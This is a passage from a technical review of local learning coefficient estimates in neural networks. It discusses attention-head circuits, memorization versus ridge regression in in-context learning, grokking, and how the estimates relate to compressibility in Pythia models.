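- At step 8,500, ablating head 0:7 mainly damaged the prediction of fragments of words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". At the end of training it damaged bracket matching, as ablating 1:5 did.
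- At step 8,500, head 0:0 predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, head 1:0 did this, and 0:0 predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago".
- To find out what head 1:5 receives from the first layer, Wang and colleagues ablated the first-layer multigram heads and recorded the output of 1:5. They then ran the intact model with only this recorded output inserted. The loss on closing brackets rose when a quotation stood inside parentheses, and this effect appeared at about the expected time. For simple parentheses, the effect was small by the end of training.
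- From the fourth stage onward, the second-layer multigram heads read increasingly from the directions into which the first-layer multigram heads write.

Wang and colleagues call this arrangement the multigram circuit. They got clues about where to look for it from the refined LLC, but most of the evidence that it exists comes from the interventions. The falling scores alone would have been ambiguous, because the slope of the divergence can also increase as the two-layer model moves away from the one-layer model. That lowers the estimate even if the head hasn't lost any patterns.

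The circuit may be more general than the tables of phrases it partly replaced, because a rule for nesting could apply to any text inside the brackets. But quotations inside parentheses are common, and a rule that handles only those could pass the same test. Testing the circuit on deeper nesting, or on combinations of brackets absent from the training data, would help to distinguish a general rule from a narrow one.

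### Do lower scores mean greater generality?

In the second layer, heads with lower scores tended to perform a task with a short description, such as induction or bracket matching, while heads with higher scores tended to store more multigrams. Wang and colleagues counted the distinct multigrams associated with each head, and this count correlated with the final score (r² = 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second).

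Low resolution probably doesn't explain this result, because it should make heads that store rare phrases look simpler than they are, and those heads still scored higher than the induction heads. But the correlations are based on at most eight heads per layer, and they depend on how phrases are counted. The count goes up by one for each memorized phrase and ignores phrases completed by induction, however many there are. This follows from treating induction as a single rule, but it assumes the classification that a test of generality would have to establish.

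The heads being compared also perform different tasks, so the induction heads' lower score doesn't show that a general solution is simpler than a specialized solution to the same task. An induction head can't complete "Chamber of" with "Commerce" if the phrase hasn't appeared earlier in the text, and a table of phrases can't continue an invented name. The score also excludes the previous-token heads that induction depends on, because the measurement holds their weights fixed. Adding those heads' scores wouldn't solve this, because the coefficients of the parts don't necessarily sum to the coefficient of the whole.

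### Breadth of use

One might instead look for generality in how evenly a head's scores spread over different kinds of data. Here are two invented heads:

| Head | Code | News | Fiction | Effective number of data types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2.99 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1.34 |

The last column is calculated by dividing each of a head's scores by their total, squaring these shares, adding the squares and taking the reciprocal. It is 3 for a head with equal scores on all three types of data and 1 for a head with a nonzero score on only one. Head A is clearly used more broadly, but this doesn't establish that it runs a general algorithm.

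Head A's scores would be the same whether it contains one algorithm that serves all three kinds of text or separate sets of narrow rules for code, news and fiction that happen to constrain its weights about equally. If the scores were exact coefficients and the loss were quadratic, one could learn more by measuring the head on the three kinds of data together. The pooled coefficient would be about 10 if the constraints were the same for each kind, and 29 if they were entirely separate.

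This test fails at low resolution, where the estimate is proportional to the total curvature. The curvature on an equal mixture is the average of the curvatures on its parts, so the pooled estimate would be about 9.7 whether or not the constraints coincide. Even at high resolution, a pooled value near 10 would show only that the same parameter directions matter on every part, and several narrow rules could still use those directions.

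Head B might be less specialized than it looks. Suppose it runs one algorithm with an exact coefficient of 200 on each kind of data, but uses it nine times as often on code as on news and 18 times as often on code as on fiction. If all the algorithm's constraints have equal curvature within each kind of data, and curvature is proportional to frequency of use, a resolution that gives a score of 18 on code gives 2.2 on news and 1.1 on fiction. These are nearly the scores in the table. Raising nβ/γ a hundredfold would change them to about 182, 105 and 71, and raising it another hundredfold would bring all three within 2% of 200. If the head instead had many rules for code and few for other text, its scores would stay uneven after these increases.

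Measuring at several resolutions can reveal whether uneven scores come from uneven demand, at least in this simple case. In practice, the sampler may become unstable long before the scores converge.

Induction head 1:6 may be an example of a general mechanism whose scores vary across kinds of data. In Hoogland and colleagues' tests, both induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, worked even on random sequences. Yet 1:6 scores higher on code than on the training text. Code may require induction more often, but this can't fully explain why the two heads score differently on the same code. Testing both heads on random sequences of only symbols and of only words would show whether 1:6 copies symbols more reliably or has more chances to copy them.

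For heads like A and B, interventions could distinguish one algorithm from many narrow rules:

- **New inputs.** Test whether the head still helps on inputs that training didn't cover, such as invented names for an induction head. A collection of narrow rules should fail on at least some of them.
- **Targeted damage.** Find the directions in the head's weights that matter most for code, disrupt them and measure the loss on news and fiction. If the head runs one algorithm, tasks that require the same operation should suffer in all three. If it holds separate rules, most of the damage should stay in code.
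- **Exchange.** Take two texts of different kinds that call for the same operation and transfer the head's internal activations for that operation from one to the other. If the operation still works, the head probably performs it in the same way in both.

Ablating a whole head is less decisive, because it removes the head's contribution whether the head implements one algorithm or twenty narrow rules. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the missing head. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that later layers sometimes counteract an ablation, so a small rise in loss doesn't prove that the head was unimportant. Researchers can guard against this by disabling the likely backups as well or by tracing the head's effect along individual paths, as Wang and colleagues did for the bracket circuit.

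### Susceptibilities

Measuring every head on every kind of data requires a new set of samples for each combination. Baker and colleagues avoid most of this work by measuring susceptibilities, which describe how a head's estimate begins to change when the data shift slightly. Replace a small fraction h of the training distribution with other data, such as code. Let φ be the rise in the training loss when only the head's weights vary. Multiplied by nβ, the average of φ is the usual weight-refined estimate. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, divided by nβ. Differentiating the sampling distribution gives

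χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L′ is the loss on the new data and L is the loss on the training data. The covariance uses only samples drawn with the original data, so one set of samples per head is enough for many shifts. Unlike a data-refined LLC, χ always refers to a rise in the training loss. The new data affect only which settings of the weights are likely.

The new data can be a single token in its context. If the value is negative after one subtracts each head's average, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less probable. Baker and colleagues interpret this as the head supporting the prediction. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the prediction.

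They applied this method to the same small language model, sampling 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation across heads. The first pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly uniform across heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the induction circuit from the other heads. The two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head all had positive weights, and every other head had a negative one. This result held in all four training runs they examined. The differences between head types are therefore consistent, though small compared with what the heads have in common.

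*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that differentiation also increased during training. The first pattern accounted for 98.8% of the variance across all 16 heads at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. The paper also maps tokens, placing them close together if the heads respond to them similarly. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence moved apart from the rest as the induction circuit formed, and a separate group of spaces and line breaks revealed a structure that earlier studies of the model had not found. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the method to Pythia-14M, a public language model. Its map of 780,000 tokens contains clusters for ordinary prose, mathematics and code-like syntax.

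The induction group is the most interesting for the question of generality, because its members involve many different words but produce similar responses across the heads. A general mechanism should produce this pattern, but a set of narrow rules in the same heads could too, so the tokens in a cluster are good candidates for the exchange test. The susceptibility estimates also use the same sampler as the LLC, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of its settings on these estimates is still poorly understood.

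## Comparing general and memorizing solutions to the same task

The attention heads in the two-layer language model perform different tasks, so comparing their LLCs can't show whether a general solution has a lower LLC than a memorizing solution to the same task. In-context linear regression allows that comparison because both solutions can be written as formulas and checked against a trained transformer's outputs to see which is the closer match. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on this problem with different numbers of tasks, M, and estimated each model's LLC.

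### Two predictors for one problem

Each training sequence contains 16 input-output pairs. The input x is a vector of eight random numbers, and the output y is the product t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The hidden task t is another vector of eight numbers, which stays the same throughout the sequence. The model predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Before training, Carroll and colleagues drew a list of tasks from a Gaussian distribution. A model with task diversity M trains only on the first M tasks in this list.

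The memorizing solution compares every listed task with the pairs seen so far and averages the tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better:

t̂ = Σₘ wₘtₘ / Σₘ wₘ, where wₘ = exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − tₘ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The general solution is ridge regression, which makes no use of the list:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the earlier inputs, Y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. With either estimate t̂, the prediction for a new input x is t̂·x. Both estimates are Bayesian averages over possible tasks. The memorizing predictor assumes that the task is on the list, while ridge regression assumes only that it was drawn from the same Gaussian distribution as the listed tasks.

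To see the difference in a smaller version of the problem, suppose that tasks are single numbers and the list contains only 1 and −1. If the true task is 1, a single noiseless pair with x = 1 gives a memorizing estimate of 1.00 and a ridge estimate of 0.89. If the true task is 0.3, which is not on the list, such a pair gives a memorizing estimate of 0.98 and a ridge estimate of 0.27. Ten such pairs bring the ridge estimate to 0.296 but move the memorizing estimate even closer to 1, the wrong task.

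The memorizing predictor's advantage on the training distribution comes mostly from the first few outputs of a sequence. Fewer than eight examples can't determine eight unknown numbers, but they may be enough to identify one task from a list.

### From ridge regression to memorization

The main transformers had two layers, four attention heads per layer and 2.65 million parameters. They all started from the same initial parameters and trained for 150,000 steps on 1,024 new sequences per step. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and another model received a newly drawn task in every sequence (M = ∞). To measure generality, Carroll and colleagues tracked the loss on new tasks from the same Gaussian distribution. This test can distinguish the two predictors, but it doesn't cover tasks outside that distribution.

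| Number of tasks M | Loss on new tasks during training | Solution at the end | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Lowest within the first 40 steps | Memorizing | D |
| 6 and 8 | Dips partway toward that of ridge | Memorizing | Near the change from D to B |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches that of ridge, then rises | Memorizing | B |
| 182 and 256 | Approaches that of ridge, then rises partway | In between | B |
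| 362 and above | Approaches that of ridge and stays near it | Ridge | B, or C if the model cannot memorize well enough |

The general solution has the higher loss in both cases B and D, but the lower λ in B and the higher λ in D.

The change in the final solution between M = 128 and M = 362 is the task diversity threshold, which Raventós and colleagues discovered in 2023. They used deeper and narrower transformers and trained them for more steps with smaller batches, so the number of tasks at the threshold is not directly comparable between the two studies. Panwar and colleagues (2024) had already noticed that models trained on fewer tasks than the threshold can approach ridge regression and then move away from it, which Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge.

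The loss on new tasks reached its minimum later in models trained on more tasks, at step 2,570 for M = 16, step 14,700 for M = 128 and step 29,700 for M = 256. After the minimum, the models trained on up to 128 tasks lost the general solution while their training loss kept improving, so this change could not have been detected from the training loss alone.

Carroll and colleagues checked this account with an analysis that did not specify the two predictors in advance. They recorded every checkpoint's outputs on 512 sequences from the one task that all the models had seen, and applied principal component analysis to all the outputs together. The second component tracked the difference between memorization and ridge regression. In a plot of the first two components, models trained on few tasks moved directly to the memorizing predictor, while models trained on an intermediate number curved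 toward ridge regression first. The two components explain only 27.5% of the variance, and this kind of analysis can produce smooth curves even from a random walk. Carroll and colleagues therefore rely on the curves only because their turning points agree with the loss on new tasks.

### The estimated coefficients cross

Explaining the pattern by a tradeoff between loss and λ requires both quantities for both solutions. The loss gap shrank as M grew, as expected. The LLC is a property of a set of parameters in a particular architecture, so the formulas for the two solutions don't have one. Carroll and colleagues therefore used the final models trained on few tasks to represent memorization and the model trained with M = ∞ to represent ridge regression.

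The estimate for the memorizing solution rose with M and crossed the estimate for ridge at about the number of tasks where transience begins. The estimator does not use the loss on new tasks, so the method does not force the crossing to coincide with the start of transience. This match is the most direct evidence in a transformer that memorization has the lower LLC when there are few tasks and the general solution does when there are more. Carroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with three smaller architectures and found qualitatively similar behavior.

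The estimated λ for the memorizing solution unexpectedly leveled off above M = 32, perhaps because the models had not fully learned that solution or because the sampling chains were too short. The trained models have about the same loss as the predictors they imitate, so anything they failed to learn must have little effect on the average loss. If short chains made the estimates too low, the true crossing is at a smaller M, and λ might keep rising where the estimate is flat.

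The value for ridge is also uncertain because it comes from a model for which ridge regression is the best possible solution, and longer chains wouldn't fix this. With 64 tasks, ridge regression is not the best solution, and the transformer eventually moves away from it. If the loss slopes downward from ridge toward memorization, ridge is not a local minimum, and the free energy formula doesn't strictly apply to it. Determining how much this matters would require the estimate and the gradient at the checkpoint closest to ridge, both computed on the 64-task data.

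In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider whether some intermediate solution, rather than the final one, governs the earlier part of training. They can't isolate such a solution, so they examine LLC curves throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC spikes at about the step where the loss on new tasks is lowest. This fits case B, which predicts a rise when memorization replaces the general solution. For larger intermediate values, the spike is weaker or absent. At those values, that step falls close to a decline in the LLC that occurs in every model, including the one that never memorizes. Hoogland and colleagues had linked a similar decline to weights shrinking to zero. Preventing the weights from shrinking in this way would show whether the decline hides a rise.

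### Why some models never leave ridge

The transformers trained on 362 or more tasks kept the general solution, although a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to the memorizing one. Carroll and colleagues expected the critical sample size for this switch to be very high when there are many tasks, but a calculation from their setup suggests it should be low.

Before any examples, ridge regression predicts zero, while the memorizing predictor uses the average of the M listed tasks. The memorizing predictor's squared error on the first output is therefore lower by 8/M on average. The formula uses loss in nats per sequence. For Gaussian noise of variance 0.125, dividing the squared error by 0.25 converts it to nats, so the memorizing predictor gains 32/M nats from the first output alone, or 0.088 nats at M = 362. Later outputs can only increase the gain.

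By the end of training, the models had seen 153.6 million sequences, for which n / log n is about 8.1 million. For the leading terms still to favor ridge, the memorizing solution's λ would have to exceed ridge's by at least 720,000. That is more than half of the 1.3 million that λ would reach if the data constrained every parameter of the model. The same problem affects the models that do switch. At M = 128 and step 14,700, when the transformer came closest to ridge, the gap in λ would have to be at least 228,000. Even with raw squared error in place of nats, the two required gaps would be about 11,000 and 3,600.

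The number of sequences seen is therefore a poor substitute for n. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to Bayesian selection, and the order of events supports that claim better than the timing does. They offer four possible explanations for why some models stay at ridge.

Limited capacity could prevent the memorizing solution from replacing ridge, because the transformer must imitate it well enough to get a lower loss than ridge. If it can't, the comparison moves to case C, and ridge should persist. Storing the list of 362 tasks shouldn't be difficult for a model of this size, since the list contains only 2,896 numbers, but comparing every listed task with the examples may be. Smaller architectures had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity has some effect.

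**Too little training.** For M = 362, the loss on new tasks was lowest at step 28,300, less than a fifth of the way through training. If the models simply needed more time, we would instead expect this turning point to approach the end of training as M approached the threshold. However, the losses for M = 182 and M = 256 were still falling slowly when training stopped.

The models may lose plasticity and be able to switch only early in training. The threshold lies very roughly where the turning point reaches the general decline in the LLC. If weights collapse during that decline, the model may lose parameters it would need for memorization.

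**A difference between Bayesian and gradient-based selection.** Gradient training may follow some other principle in which loss and λ both matter but enter differently.

To distinguish the capacity explanation from the others, researchers could train the same architecture to reproduce the memorizing predictor's outputs directly, for example at M = 512. If no model imitates the predictor well enough to beat ridge, capacity is the obstacle. If one does, researchers can measure the LLC missing from the comparison, then train the model further on the ordinary data to see whether it remains a memorizer.

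### A tradeoff without the LLC

Other explanations of transience make no use of λ, so the phenomenon by itself is weak evidence that λ is the relevant quantity. The closest alternative is the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues. They compress the code and data needed to run each predictor and take the smallest resulting size, K, as its complexity. After N training steps, they set

log-odds of memorizing over general = γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

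where ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the transformer's outputs. The exponent 1 − α reflects an assumption that a transformer gains less and less evidence from each further step, in line with the power laws that describe how loss falls with data.

Across different network widths, context lengths and task dimensions, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression transformers' predictions. However, fitting its three free constants sets much of what Carroll and colleagues' version would have to predict. For instance, γ sets the timescale, so the formula can't get the timescale wrong as the calculation with 153.6 million sequences does.

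The two accounts also give different times for the switch between solutions. In the free energy formula, the penalty grows with log n, and doubling the ratio of the λ gap to the loss gap a little more than doubles the critical sample size, from 670,000 to 1.4 million in the earlier example. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty stays fixed and the evidence grows more slowly than N. With an illustrative α of 0.5, doubling the ratio of the two gaps makes the switch happen four times as late.

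Carroll and colleagues' turning points aren't yet enough to choose between these formulas. When M rises 8-fold, from 16 to 128, the step with the lowest loss on new tasks comes only 5.7 times as late. But the model is closest to ridge at that step, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues predict the later step at which it is equally close to both predictors. The learning rate was also still rising during the first 50,000 steps. Measured by accumulated learning rate instead of steps, the turning point comes 33 times as late at M = 128 as at M = 16. A fair test would require a constant learning rate and the same definition of the switch for both formulas.

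The findings also conflict at high task diversity. Raventós and colleagues reported that transformers above the threshold only get closer to ridge as training continues. In the task with balls and urns, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift toward memorization even at high diversity. On this view, the threshold is the number of tasks at which the switch takes longer than anyone trains. The switch could still effectively never happen if the two predictors gave nearly the same outputs. Carroll and colleagues' results are compatible with a drift. For M = 362, 512 and 724, the loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, so it must have been somewhat higher afterward, though the rising learning rate could also have caused this. Longer training would help distinguish the explanations, because a capacity limit should stop the drift, while a slow accumulation of evidence should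 let it continue.

Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers memorize more, and that the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Since K doesn't depend on the architecture, the formula can describe this effect only if β is refitted. The LLC does depend on the architecture, so one could check whether the gap in λ between the two solutions narrows in wider models. Wurgaft and colleagues call their assumed link between compressed size and complexity in a transformer a crucial limitation, and suggest improving it with architecture-dependent measures, including the LLC.

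### A race between circuits that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, explain transience by how circuits form. They trained small transformers with two attention layers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two labeled characters followed by an unlabeled third. One of the labeled characters always belongs to the same class as the third, and each of the 12,800 classes keeps the same label throughout training.

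A model can find the matching character and copy its label, which works even if the labels are new. It can also memorize which label goes with the class, using the sequence only to see which two labels it can choose from. To see which strategy dominates, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels. A model that copies then gives the swapped label, and a model that relies on memory gives the old one.

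The general strategy dominated first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and memorization then took over. Singh and colleagues traced the change to the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one. The second layer hardly changed. When the researchers put its final weights into earlier checkpoints, the models still switched to memorization at the usual time. The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer and share the second, which Singh and colleagues call coopetition.

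The sharing helps explain why the general strategy appears at all. When labels are reassigned in every sequence, only the general strategy works, yet transformers trained on such data got stuck on a long plateau. They learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave them a second layer from a model that had ended up memorizing. Even a second layer from a model trained only on data that require memorization could help if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training, but after that it was too specialized.

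The free energy formula doesn't predict this result. On data that only the general strategy can solve, memorization provides no competing low-loss solution, so a Bayesian learner should adopt the general strategy without delay. The delay comes from the difficulty of forming several parts of a circuit at once, which the formula's leading terms leave out.

Singh and colleagues reproduce the race in a toy model with four vectors. The general mechanism needs a, b and c, and the memorizing mechanism needs d, b and c. Training minimizes

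(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

where ⊗ forms all products of the vectors' entries, starred vectors are the correct values, and μ is the general mechanism's disadvantage. The last term prevents both mechanisms from staying in full use. The vectors a, b and c have 20 entries each, while d has 160, which makes it slower to learn. With μ = 0.1, training finds the general mechanism first and then replaces it. With μ = 0, the general mechanism stays.

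This toy model is simple enough to calculate λ. At μ = 0, either mechanism can bring the loss to zero. In the general solution, the data fix a, b and c except for two ways of rescaling them against each other, which constrains 58 directions. The last term fixes all 160 entries of d at zero, for a total of 218. In the memorizing solution, d, b and c account for 198 constrained directions and a for the other 20, which gives the same total. The loss is quadratic in all of these directions, so λ is half of 218, or 109, for both solutions. Training still favors the general mechanism, despite the equal losses and coefficients, because it forms faster. A general solution that appears first therefore need not have the lower λ.

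The μ = 0 case also led Singh and colleagues to a way to make the general strategy last in a transformer. In the original data, the matching character was usually a different drawing of the same class. They replaced it with an exact copy of the third character, which made the general strategy more accurate. The strategy then persisted, and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer either. Both the race and the tradeoff between loss and λ imply that the general solution should stay once memorization no longer has the lower loss, so this result doesn't favor one over the other.

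Varying the starting point of training separates the two explanations better. Singh and colleagues first trained models on data that only memorization can solve, then moved them to the ordinary data. Models moved early went through the usual phase of general behavior, while models moved later kept memorizing. In the free energy formula, the preference depends on the losses, the coefficients and n, but not on the route to a solution. A similar test with Carroll and colleagues' transformers could start from a memorizing model and then raise M far above the threshold.

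Carroll and colleagues review two other explanations that also do not depend on λ. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) propose that transformers learn to use the context faster than they memorize, and that a penalty on the context-using mechanism can later remove it. Chan and colleagues (2024) propose that using the context is at first more accurate for rare classes, but that memorization becomes more accurate once the model has seen enough examples. The general solution would then have the lower loss early in training and the higher loss later, so it would not need to be simpler to come first. Measuring each strategy's loss separately for rare and common classes would show whether this happens.

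### Grokking reverses the order

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data, and a general solution later replaces the memorizing one. Researchers first described grokking in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but the LLC studies discussed here used small networks of other kinds. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden neurons, the networks soon fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their accuracy on other sums stayed poor for a long time. The estimated LLC, averaged over 100 training runs, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on those other sums improved sharply. The estimates used only the training data.

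The LLC kept falling after both accuracies had leveled off, which Cullen and colleagues attribute to weight decay simplifying the network further. The trace of the Hessian rose and fell with the LLC until the end of the grokking phase, when the two diverged. During the transition, the LLC estimate may therefore have mainly reflected the curvature of the loss.

Cullen and colleagues derive several exact formulas for λ, but these don't settle whether the memorizing or the general solution has the lower value. For these networks, the formula for early memorization gives a value between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the formula for a typical general solution gives ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1) = 80,896. The two results are not comparable because the memorizing formula applies when the hidden layer is fixed, while the general one applies when every weight can vary. The general value is also lower if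 only some of the neurons do distinct work, and Cullen and colleagues treat it as a reference value that trained networks may stay below. The evidence that memorization is more complex in these networks therefore comes from the fall in the estimates of λ.

Their final estimates also grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, although networks of every width generalized. One therefore can't assign a single λ to "the general solution to modular addition" and use it for another architecture. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (December 2025) describes a more extreme case in a footnote, where a wide network meant to memorize a sine-wave regression problem had a lower LLC than a linear model that used the right frequencies. Because the architectures differed, the comparison provides little evidence about which solution either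 one would tend toward.

The main grokking experiment in that paper tested whether free energy predicts how long a network takes to generalize. It used 500 small networks trained on 40% of all possible sums in addition modulo 53, and estimated the LLC before and after grokking in the 168 that grokked. The time between memorization and generalization was weakly related to the change in free energy. The direction is hard to interpret because the paper's formula implies an upward slope, but the paper treats a downward slope as support. A second experiment, on toy networks like those that shift from a pentagon to a hexagon, was inconclusive.

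The hypothesis also gives a reason to expect a weak relationship. It comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier between two states, but the experiment used the difference between the states instead. The paper lists measuring the barrier as future work. Studying the other 332 networks might help too, since a theory of when networks grok should also account for those that don't.

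### Why equal loss makes a difference

In the regression experiments, at intermediate M, the memorizing solution has lower loss and the general solution has lower λ, so which one is preferred can change as n grows. In grokking, both solutions have almost no training loss, so the preference depends only on the difference in λ.

A network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 53, for example, has about n = 1,124 training examples. If the general solution's λ were lower by 100, its free energy would be lower by about 700 on the leading terms, and this difference would be the same at every training step. A larger n would strengthen the preference for the general solution, never reverse it.

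The leading terms can thus explain why a network stays at the general solution, but not why it memorizes first. Weight decay may also affect which solution the network reaches, along with the optimization dynamics and the lower-order terms. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes, and a difference in that penalty could move the network between two solutions with equal loss on the data.

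A crossover in λ is still possible in grokking, but finding it would require varying the number of training examples. The hackathon project on modular addition estimated λ at about 8p for general solutions and about one per memorized example for memorizing solutions. If both figures held for the same network at p = 53, the two solutions would have equal coefficients at about 424 examples, or 15% of all sums. Below that number, memorization would have the lower λ, and a Bayesian learner would not move from it to the general solution. Training networks on 5% to 40% of all sums and estimating both coefficients at each fraction would show whether grokking disappears where the coefficients cross.

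## How far estimates can be trusted in billion-parameter language models

Nobody knows the exact coefficient of a large language model, so researchers can only check estimates against other measurements that should be related to λ. Two studies did this with Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates for whole models with how far each model could be compressed. Ji and colleagues compared estimates for single components with the effect of removing each component, and also measured how far the sampler moves a model from its trained state. The compression results are encouraging, but the sampler results raise doubts about what the estimates measure.

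### From volume to bits

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a dataset to someone who has the same untrained network. The sender can first transmit a setting of the weights, then the data in a code based on the network's predictions with those weights. Better weights shorten the encoded data, but specifying them precisely takes more bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for n data points, some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only λ log n to leading order. A solution that fills a large volume of parameter space has a short description because many weight settings would do equally well. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can represent their true distribution, both strong assumptions for text.

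They then give a less formal argument about quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. With d weights and a grid spacing of h, each cell of the grid has a volume proportional to h^d. If one makes the cells as large as possible without exceeding V(ε), the volume of settings within the loss tolerance ε, the number of bits per weight is roughly

b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

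At a fixed tolerance, a model with twice the λ should therefore need twice as many bits per weight.

But a cell whose volume is small enough may still have the wrong shape. For the loss (u + v)² and a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume of good settings is 0.04, so by this argument square cells could have sides of 0.2. Rounding could then shift u and v by 0.1 each in the same direction and raise the loss to 0.04, which is 400 times the tolerance. A code could use cells of this volume if it stretched them along the direction that leaves u + v unchanged, but rounding each weight separately cannot do this. The formula is therefore better treated as a reason to expect a trend than as a prediction of how many bits quantization needs.

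### The quantization test

Urdshals and colleagues quantized Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each number of grid levels, they chose the grid range that gave the lowest loss and clipped weights outside it. They then found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. The relation was nearly linear over part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 for each fit. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

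The linear fits exclude some of the plotted checkpoints. The study also omits all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs appear to have been unstable there. At step 90,000, quantization failed for two of the small models. The R² values therefore apply only to the parts of training where a line fits, so they don't measure how well the LLC predicts compressibility throughout training.

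Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave weaker results:

| Method | What it measures | Relation to the LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, range chosen to minimize the loss | Levels needed | Rises, and is linear over part of training |
| Quantization, range set by the largest weight | Levels needed | Rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorization into smaller matrices | Share of parameters needed | Mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the 6.9B model |
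| Noise proportional to each weight | Noise tolerated | Mostly falls, as expected |
| Noise of equal size in every weight | Noise tolerated | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss afterward | Curves too irregular for a comparison |

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller matrices by discarding its smallest singular values. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the 6.9B model levels off because, late in training, its loss curve bends sharply where the loss has risen by 1 to 1.5 nats, well above the 0.5 nats they allow. The method can do little to compress the smallest models because it leaves the embedding matrices intact, and these hold most of the parameters.

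The result for noise of equal size is more worrying, because the distribution that the LLC estimator samples from also pulls equally on every weight. If the estimates measured sensitivity to random displacements, they should have matched the results of this test well. The likely explanation in the paper is that the weights change in size during training. This could also affect the quantization result. If a model's weights double in size but it still tolerates only the same absolute rounding error, it needs about twice as many quantization levels, even if λ hasn't changed.

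### A trend that both measurements share

The LLC estimates rise smoothly with the training step in all but the three smallest models. The number of levels needed also rises, and its curve looks much the same plotted against either the LLC or the training step. Urdshals and colleagues point out that this is expected, since the LLC rises with the step.

Any two quantities that rise smoothly can produce a good linear fit. For example, a straight line relating the logarithm of the training step to its fifth root at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 has an R² of 0.99. An R² of 0.98 therefore doesn't show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the training step or the training loss, which also changes steadily. Comparing the changes between neighboring checkpoints would be a harder test because it removes most of the shared trend.

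The size of the estimates, which are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters, doesn't fit the formula either. With λ = 300, 6.9 billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 300 bits for the whole model, or 0.00000004 bits per weight. The experiment's coarsest grid, with three values, uses about 1.6 bits per weight. Both the low estimates and the inefficiency of rounding each weight separately could contribute to this gap, so the experiment can support only the direction of the relation.

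### Settings and cost

For these estimates, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 300 and four chains. Each chain ran for 200 steps in models with fewer than a billion parameters and 100 steps in larger ones, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. Before preconditioning adapted it to each parameter, the step size ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest.

A single estimate for the 6.9B model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 graphics processor with 141 GB of memory, and its chains processed about 26 million tokens. A curve with 20 checkpoints would take about 70 hours, and measuring it at three resolutions would take 210. These run times are manageable, but longer chains would quickly become impractical. At the same speed, 4,000-step chains like those Carroll and colleagues used for their small regression transformers would take about 140 hours per checkpoint.

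Urdshals and colleagues list three serious problems with current practice:

- The theorems that guarantee convergence for SGLD require conditions such as shrinking step sizes and long chains, and some of their technical conditions fail for some neural networks.
- The effect of the inverse temperature is not fully understood. In theory it should cancel out, but in practice it changes the estimates, and the value that theory recommends isn't stable in these models. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model at the same settings, on the hypothesis that the settings don't distort this comparison.
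- The estimates are unrealistically low for networks of this size.

The hypothesis in the second item is hard to extend from checkpoints of one model to general and specialized mechanisms, because the same setting can distort the estimates for the two kinds of mechanism by different amounts.

The low values may be partly due to the way the estimate is calculated. The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, so at nβ = 30 an estimate of 150 means that the sampled models have an average loss 5 nats higher than the trained model's. A model that assigns equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8 nats. If the trained model's loss is 2 nats, the estimate can't exceed about 265 unless the sampled models do worse on average than uniform guessing. This ceiling depends on nβ and the loss, but not on the number of parameters, so these settings could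 not produce an accurate estimate if the true λ were a million.

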